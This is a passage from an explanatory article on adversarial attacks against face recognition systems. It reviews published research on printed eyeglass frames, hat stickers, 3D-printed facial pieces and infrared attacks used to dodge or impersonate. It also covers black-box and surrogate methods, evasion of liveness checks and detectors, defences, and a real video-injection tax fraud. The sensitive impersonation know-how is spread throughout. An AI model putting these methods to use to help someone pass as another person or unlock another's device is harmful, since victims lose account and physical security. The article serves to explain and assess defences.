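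The 2016 tests also had no comparison with ordinary glasses. Sharif and colleagues made one in 2018 by digitally adding realistic but harmless frames to photographs. A newly trained 143-person recogniser misidentified people 26.87% of the time, and a ten-person one did so 7.81% of the time. Some of the perfect dodging scores against the earlier 143-person recogniser may therefore have come simply from wearing glasses. This is less likely to explain successful impersonation, because ordinary frames produced a match with a randomly chosen target less than 1% of the time.

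The team trained four recognisers to cope with ordinary glasses, then tried the 2016 method on them again, with the same three people wearing the printed glasses. Dodging succeeded in 67% of video frames on average and impersonation in 31%. Bauer still passed as Jovovich in 63% of frames, but six of the twelve impersonations never succeeded. The wearers moved their heads further than before, which made the test harder. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the old method, because the targets had already been impersonated using a newer one. In informal tests, the old method did badly when the lighting changed.

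*Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) reports an independent test of the team's newer eyeglasses with ten volunteers, more wearers than in the earlier tests. The glasses could impersonate people in digital images but failed when the volunteers wore them. The paper attributes the failure to the small area of the frames and the use of recognisers trained on very large collections of faces.

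The frames were also more conspicuous than the 2016 researchers had hoped. In the 2018 study, 301 people looked at pictures of frames online and judged whether each design was real or made by an algorithm. They judged 61% of the real designs to be real, but only 34% of those made for physical use with the 2016 method. They weren't looking at a person wearing the glasses, though, and a passer-by who isn't asked to look for fakes might notice nothing.

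### Dodging a camera that keeps watching

Bauer pointed out in a lecture about the work that a success rate that is excellent for impersonating someone can be useless for hiding. The example was glasses that fool a recogniser in 90% of video frames. They are certain to get the wearer past a laptop's face login, because one success is enough. But they are no protection at a political protest, because the camera needs to recognise the wearer only once. If the frames were independent, the camera would have an 88% chance of doing so within 20 frames.

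Someone who wants privacy would do better if the software never found their face. Sharif and colleagues tested this approach on the Viola-Jones detector, then the most widely used program for finding faces. The detector runs each part of a picture through increasingly complex tests and discards any part that fails one, so an attacker needs to make the face fail only one test.

Each test adds up the results of many yes-or-no checks, and such checks have no useful gradient. If a measurement has to exceed 0.5 and is now 0.4, a tiny change to a pixel doesn't change the result. The researchers replaced each check with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the cut-off, so they could calculate which changes brought the total closer to failing the test.

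Changing only the pixels of the face hid it from the detector in 19 of 20 celebrity photographs, but the changes were noticeable. When the researchers first added accessories, such as a blond wig, a winter hat and bright contact lenses, they hid the face in all 20 with changes less than a fifth as large. They did this only digitally, so a real wig and hat may not fool a detector.

### Training a recogniser to resist the frames

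A developer can try to protect a recogniser from such attacks by including altered pictures in its training, which is called adversarial training. The usual version spreads small changes over the whole picture. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) reports that this version protects poorly against eyeglass frames. The researchers reproduced the dodging attack digitally on a ten-person recogniser. Under strong attack, the recogniser identified the right person less than 40% of the time, even with the best version of this defence they tried. The defence also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 percentage points, to below 70%.

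Another standard defence, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. It did worse, with accuracy below 20% even under fairly weak attacks. Both methods prepare a recogniser for slight changes across the whole picture, whereas the frames make drastic changes in one small area.

Wu and colleagues trained recognisers on pictures in which a program had placed a small rectangle of adversarial noise over the most damaging spot it could find. Like the printed glasses, the rectangle hides part of the face behind an adversarial pattern, though it doesn't look like glasses. *FACESEC* (2021) reports that this training improved a VGG-based recogniser's robustness to the eyeglass attack by 80% but failed against other attacks, such as a patterned face mask.

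Eyeglass frames have a small area, which gives attackers good reason to switch to larger objects. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to avoid recognition, explains that this limitation led researchers to try bigger patches and stickers. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes 3D-printed textures worn on the face, which can also get past some checks for fakes.

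## Does eyeglass impersonation work on systems the attacker cannot inspect?

Eyeglass impersonation sometimes works on these systems, but much less reliably than when the attacker has the recogniser's parameters. Banks and phone makers keep those secret, so an attacker can't calculate the gradients that produced the 2016 frames. The attacker can instead try many patterns on the real system and use its scores to improve them. The attacker can also design the frames on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and hope the frames also fool the real system.

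### Searching with the system's own scores

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues tried the search on Face++, a commercial service. Customers uploaded labelled photographs, and Face++ trained a recogniser that they could query but not inspect. For each picture, the recogniser returned the three most likely people and a confidence score for each. The researchers trained theirs on the same photographs of ten people that they had used for their own smaller recogniser.

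The attack uses particle swarm optimisation, a search method modelled on a flock of birds. It starts with 25 pairs of glasses in random colours. After each round, the colours of every pair move partly towards the best version of that pair so far and partly towards the best version of any pair. Suppose one colour value is 0.3 now, was 0.5 in that pair's best version, and was 0.7 in the best version of any pair. If it moves by a quarter of the first difference plus half of the second, it becomes 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.55. The real search also adds some randomness.

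To compare patterns, the researchers multiplied the target's rank by the top score and divided by the target's score. A target in third place with a score of 20, behind a leader with 80, gives 3 × 80/20 = 12. A target in first place gives 1, the lowest possible value. If the target wasn't among the three names listed, the pattern got a fixed value of 50, so the search couldn't tell which of these patterns were better. The researchers then had the search try to impersonate someone who was on the list first, in the hope that the target would also appear there.

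| Person in the photograph | Target | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Clive Owen | Bauer | 109 |
| Drew Barrymore | Bhagavatula | 134 |
| A 33-year-old Asian woman | Sharif | 25 |
| The same woman | Clive Owen | 59 |

The researchers tested four pairs of people, including two chosen because they looked difficult. They ran the search three times for each pair, and it succeeded every time. Face++ allowed 50,000 free queries a month, so a limit like that would not have stopped the attack.

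However, the researchers added the glasses to photographs digitally, so the test doesn't show that the patterns would work when printed and worn. The result for Sharif is also weaker than it looks. The search began with 25 pairs and needed only 25 queries, so one of the random starting patterns must have worked. Any glasses may have made Face++ favour him, and the researchers suspected a similar bias in their own ten-person recogniser.

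A login gives an attacker far less information, usually only success or failure. Two of the four searches would also exceed even NIST's higher limit of 100 consecutive failed attempts. An attacker at a real camera would also have to print and put on a new pair of glasses for each query.

### Practising on a surrogate

An attacker with a surrogate model can do most of the work out of the owner's sight. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues showed that even a crude surrogate can be enough to cause mistakes in the target model. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits to MetaMind, a service that trained a classifier with 94.97% accuracy and returned only its top label for each query.

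The researchers then played an attacker who had only 150 other digits. They had MetaMind label these and trained a surrogate on the labels. They used the surrogate's gradients to find the direction of change to each digit that would alter the surrogate's output fastest, and moved every pixel a small step in that direction. They had MetaMind label the altered digits, added them to the training set, and trained the surrogate again. Each round doubled the set, so 100 starting digits would become 6,400 after six rounds. Querying MetaMind with random noise instead hadn't worked, because noise looks nothing like a digit.

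The finished surrogate was only 81.20% accurate, but MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with it. When the researchers started from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, the surrogate's accuracy fell to 67.00%, and MetaMind still misclassified 78.72% of the resulting examples.

Surrogates also worked across different kinds of model. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 labels from each. Amazon's classifier got 96.19% of the altered inputs wrong, and Google's got 88.94% wrong. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that customers were meant to train the attacked Google service on their own data. Google's Cloud Vision came already trained on large amounts of Google's data.

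These results are weak evidence about impersonation, because any wrong answer counted as a success. As the researchers made larger changes to the digits, MetaMind increasingly labelled them as 4s or 8s, whatever the original digit. Errors like these would be enough to dodge a face recogniser, but someone breaking into a particular person's account needs the system to recognise them as that person.

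### How close must the copy be?

Impersonation transfers less well than dodging because it needs the target to overtake the wearer, while dodging works if anyone does. Suppose again that the wearer's logit is 3 higher than the target's. On the surrogate, each of 100 frame pixels shifts the difference by 0.04 in the target's favour, a total of 4, so the glasses work. Suppose the real recogniser responds to each pixel just as strongly, but sometimes in the opposite direction. If 80 pixels favour the target and 20 favour the wearer, the total shift is only 60 × 0.04 = 2.4, and the recogniser still names the wearer. For the impersonation to work, at least 88 of the 100 pixels have to favour the target.

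*FACESEC* measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters. It trained five recognisers to identify the same 100 people, then used digitally added glasses to try to make each recogniser mistake one person for another chosen person. When the attack didn't use the target's architecture, the study built the surrogate by combining the four other networks, because a pattern that fools several models is more likely to fool another. When the attack didn't use the target's training data, the study trained the surrogate on other photographs of the same people.

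| Recogniser attacked | Neither known | Training data known | Architecture known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 1% | 1% | 3% | 95% |
| FaceNet | 0% | 0% | 28% | 99% |
| ArcFace18 | 1% | 1% | 5% | 89% |
| ArcFace50 | 2% | 2% | 3% | 67% |
| ArcFace101 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 58% |

The last column shows white-box attacks, in which the attacker could reproduce the recogniser completely. Knowing the architecture helped more than knowing the training data, but even then impersonation succeeded 5% of the time or less, except with FaceNet. Dodging was easier, succeeding 26% to 90% of the time when the attacker knew the architecture and 3% to 23% when the attacker knew neither the architecture nor the training data.

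The small area of the frames was part of the difficulty. Attackers who knew neither the architecture nor the training data achieved impersonation in 11% to 23% of attempts by spreading faint noise over the whole picture. The researchers also tested recognisers that compare templates, as many login systems do. Against these, glasses and other wearable patterns made on surrogate models had success rates that were usually below 10%.

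Stealing a model would help an impersonator most here. An attacker who recovered a recogniser's parameters, or an equivalent set, would move from the first column of the table to the last. A copy made by distillation might fall anywhere between them, because two models can agree on nearly every ordinary photograph and still respond differently to a strange pattern. Papernot's surrogates were trained on the target's answers but FACESEC's were not, so the table doesn't measure how much such training would help. It also doesn't give the minimum fidelity at which impersonation starts to work.

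### A generator of eyeglass patterns

In their 2018 study, Sharif and colleagues used a generator to produce the patterns instead of calculating them one at a time. It was like the generators used in model inversion, but it made pictures of frames instead of faces. They first trained it and its discriminator on 16,680 pictures based on real eyeglass designs, then trained it further to fool both the discriminator and a recogniser. This made the frames look more natural without a mathematical definition of "natural".

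The generator needed the recogniser's gradients, so this was another white-box attack. Sharif, Bhagavatula and Bauer wore the generated eyeglasses in front of a camera while moving their heads. Across four recognisers, dodging succeeded in 97% of video frames on average and impersonation in about 68%, compared with 67% and 31% for the 2016 method.

The average impersonation rate overstates the attack's success, because the team tried another target whenever one failed and averaged only 12 results from 22 targets. If the other ten attempts had failed in every frame, the overall rate would be about 37%. Still, in eight of the 12 reported cases, more than a fifth of the frames passed a confidence threshold.

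Lighting affected these glasses less than the older ones. The researchers measured how the printed colours changed under a lamp and included those changes in the training. With illumination from about 110 to 850 lux, roughly the range from a dim corridor to a bright shop, impersonation succeeded in 61% of frames. When they left these changes out of the training, Sharif's average dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%.

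The effect of head angle depended on the recogniser. For the two based on VGG, each degree the wearer looked up, down or to the side reduced the odds of success by about 6%, so looking 10 degrees away from straight ahead roughly halved them. For the two based on another network, OpenFace, looking up or down made the glasses work better.

The team also tested a detector, a separate network trained to spot adversarial pictures. It made no mistakes on ordinary attacks against 20 people it hadn't seen in training. But when they trained the generator to fool the detector too, every digital dodging attempt still succeeded, as did at least 90% of impersonations. A detector that works on known attacks may fail against an attacker who has a copy of it.

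People found the new frames more convincing than the old ones, but less convincing than real designs. In the online study, they judged 45% of the generated patterns for physical use to be real, compared with 34% of the 2016 patterns. The top 14% of the generated patterns were as convincing as the more convincing half of the real designs. These top patterns matter more than the average because an attacker can generate many patterns and choose among them.

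The researchers tested transfer only for dodging. Of the video frames that fooled the VGG recognisers, 44% to 52% also fooled the OpenFace recognisers. In the other direction, the figure was 20% to 28%. They did not report whether a wearer who passed as a chosen person on one recogniser would pass as the same person on another.

### Glasses under infrared light

Many access-control systems photograph faces in near-infrared light, which is invisible to people and works in the dark. Researchers had suspected that these systems might be harder to fool, because infrared pictures have one channel instead of three colour channels and vary less with the surrounding light. In *Accessorize in the Dark* (2023), Cohen and Sharif tested this with eyeglass frames printed in shades of grey.

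The recognisers compared the template of an infrared picture with those of ordinary photographs in a gallery and chose the closest. Cohen and Sharif therefore calculated patterns that raised the similarity to the target and lowered the similarity to the wearer. They also penalised patterns that left any other person's similarity within 0.2 of the target's. If the target scored 0.50 and a third person 0.35, the penalty would favour patterns that widened the gap, so that a slight printing error wouldn't make the recogniser choose the third person. In digital tests against one recogniser, the full method succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 84% when it only raised the similarity to the target.

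Three people then wore the frames in a dark room and were photographed ten times per attempt. In the white-box tests, dodging succeeded in 98.33% of photographs and impersonation in 77.77%, averaged over six recognisers. Infrared light alone therefore offers little protection. But the recognisers always returned the closest match, however weak, so a system with a strict threshold would have rejected some of these impersonations.

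The researchers also tried the worn glasses on recognisers they hadn't designed them for. Impersonation transferred between three models from one family, LightCNN, in up to 36.66% of photographs, but never between those models and an unrelated network, ResNeSt. These are small samples, but the digital tests showed the same pattern, with transfer rates of 25% to 65% within the family and less than 0.4% outside it. An attacker could therefore benefit from knowing which public model a company had started from, even if the company had since trained it further.

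### Hats, masks and phones

In 2019, Komkov and Petiushko presented AdvHat, a printed paper sticker worn on the front of a hat. It achieved dodging rather than impersonation, because it stopped ArcFace, a leading public recogniser, from matching the wearer to their own photograph. The attack also transferred to other models.

The same limit applies to a newer attack that uses a patch on the forehead. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, built a grey pattern by adding one soft blob at a time and keeping those that most reduced the similarity score. They needed about 10,000 queries to an ArcFace model but no access to its parameters. The patch also worked against a FaceNet model they had not used to design it. An attacker can easily make that many queries to a model on their own computer, but a locked phone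 wouldn't allow them.

The strongest published evidence of impersonation on commercial products comes from masks rather than glasses. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) describes 3D-printed pieces that volunteers stuck to their faces. The researchers adjusted a small set of numbers that control the shape and texture of a model face, rather than each point of the surface separately, which made the calculation faster and helped the results transfer. Wearers passed as other people on two commercial recognition services, one phone and one access-control system. According to *Face De-Identification*, the physical tests covered two phones and two access-control systems in all.

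In January 2021, the Chinese company RealAI said that its researchers had used glasses with a printed pattern to unlock 19 Android phones in about 15 minutes, but had failed to unlock a twentieth phone, an iPhone 11. If the claim is accurate, this is the most direct demonstration of eyeglass impersonation on products people use. But the figures come from RealAI, which sells tools for testing and protecting AI systems, and they are much weaker evidence than an experiment that outsiders could repeat.

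*Ghost Attack* (2026) mixes the target's features into the camera's view of the attacker, who needs no glasses or mask. It does this with Pepper's ghost, a stage illusion in which a reflection appears to float in front of the audience. The paper reports a high success rate on five open-source recognisers, without access to their parameters or scores. The attack happens between the face and the camera, so it would be hard to carry out unnoticed at a staffed checkpoint.

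Fooling an unknown commercial system without querying it remains difficult. *Face De-Identification* calls this a central challenge and notes that flat accessories are less effective against commercial systems. *Adversarial Camouflage* says that recent physical attacks often need special equipment, fabrication or a separate calculation for each identity.

### What stands in the way

Strict thresholds are the simplest defence. In the 2018 tests, setting a threshold for each recogniser cut the average impersonation rate from about 68% of frames to 37%. It prevented impersonation in every frame in four of the 12 cases, but three impersonators still succeeded in more than 70% of frames.

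**Depth cameras** measure how far each part of the face is from the camera. A flat pattern can change the colours a camera records but not the shape of the wearer's nose or cheeks. The iPhone 11 in RealAI's test has a depth camera, which may explain why it resisted the attack, but one phone is too small a sample to measure the effect. The 3D-printed pieces are a response to this kind of check, since they change the shape of the face as well as its colours.

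**Liveness detection** tries to confirm that a real face is in front of the camera. Sharif and colleagues wrote in 2016 that it could largely stop people who held up photographs or wore printed masks. Someone in patterned glasses is harder to stop this way because they can blink, speak and turn their head like anyone else. Some checks look for signs of printed material instead, and *Face De-Identification* says the risk of being detected by them limits flat accessories. The 3D-printed pieces got past four commercial services of this kind, and *Ghost Attack* reports fooling liveness checks and face recognition at the same time.

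**Adversarial training** made infrared impersonation harder but did not make dodging harder. Cohen and Sharif retrained their most accurate recogniser on faces partly covered by adversarial rectangles, the defence Wu and colleagues had proposed. The success rate of worn impersonations fell from 96.66% to 36.66%, while dodging still succeeded in 96.66% of photographs. Impersonation results varied widely between wearers, with one passing as the target in all ten photographs, another in one and the third in none. The fall from 91% to 53% in the much larger digital tests is better evidence that the defence helps.

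The defence also reduced accuracy in ordinary use only slightly, from 99.80% to 99.56%. How well it works depends on the network and on the object worn. When *FACESEC* applied the same defence to FaceNet, the success rate of dodging with a patterned face mask fell from 100% to 24%, but the defence helped much less against glasses and stickers.

**Checks for anything covering the face** would address the problem more directly. Patterned frames are useless if the system asks everyone to take off their glasses. Cohen and Sharif suggest having a person check that nobody is wearing an accessory. An operator could introduce this immediately but would have to pay for it. Neither they nor Sharif and colleagues measured how many wearers a guard would stop, and phone logins have no guard to ask people to remove their glasses.

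### How criminals fool face recognition

Recorded fraud, including the attempts on ID.me, mostly involves disguises or false pictures and videos. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a case in China in which two people got past the face check on a local government tax system, starting in 2018. They bought photographs of their victims, turned them into videos, and made a phone send these to the system instead of its camera feed. They issued fake invoices through a shell company and collected about $77 million.

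An inserted video has practical advantages over patterned glasses. The fraudster needs a photograph of the victim but no surrogate model or printed pattern, and can work from home. They can also reuse the same equipment on other victims, while most eyeglass patterns have to be recalculated for each wearer and target. To stop inserted videos, an operator has to verify that the picture comes from a genuine camera. A better recogniser alone won't help, because the video does show the victim's face.

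No crime is known to have involved adversarial glasses. That is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the system would record a successful impersonation as an ordinary visit by the victim. But criminals have had little reason to use a method harder and less reliable than their existing ones.
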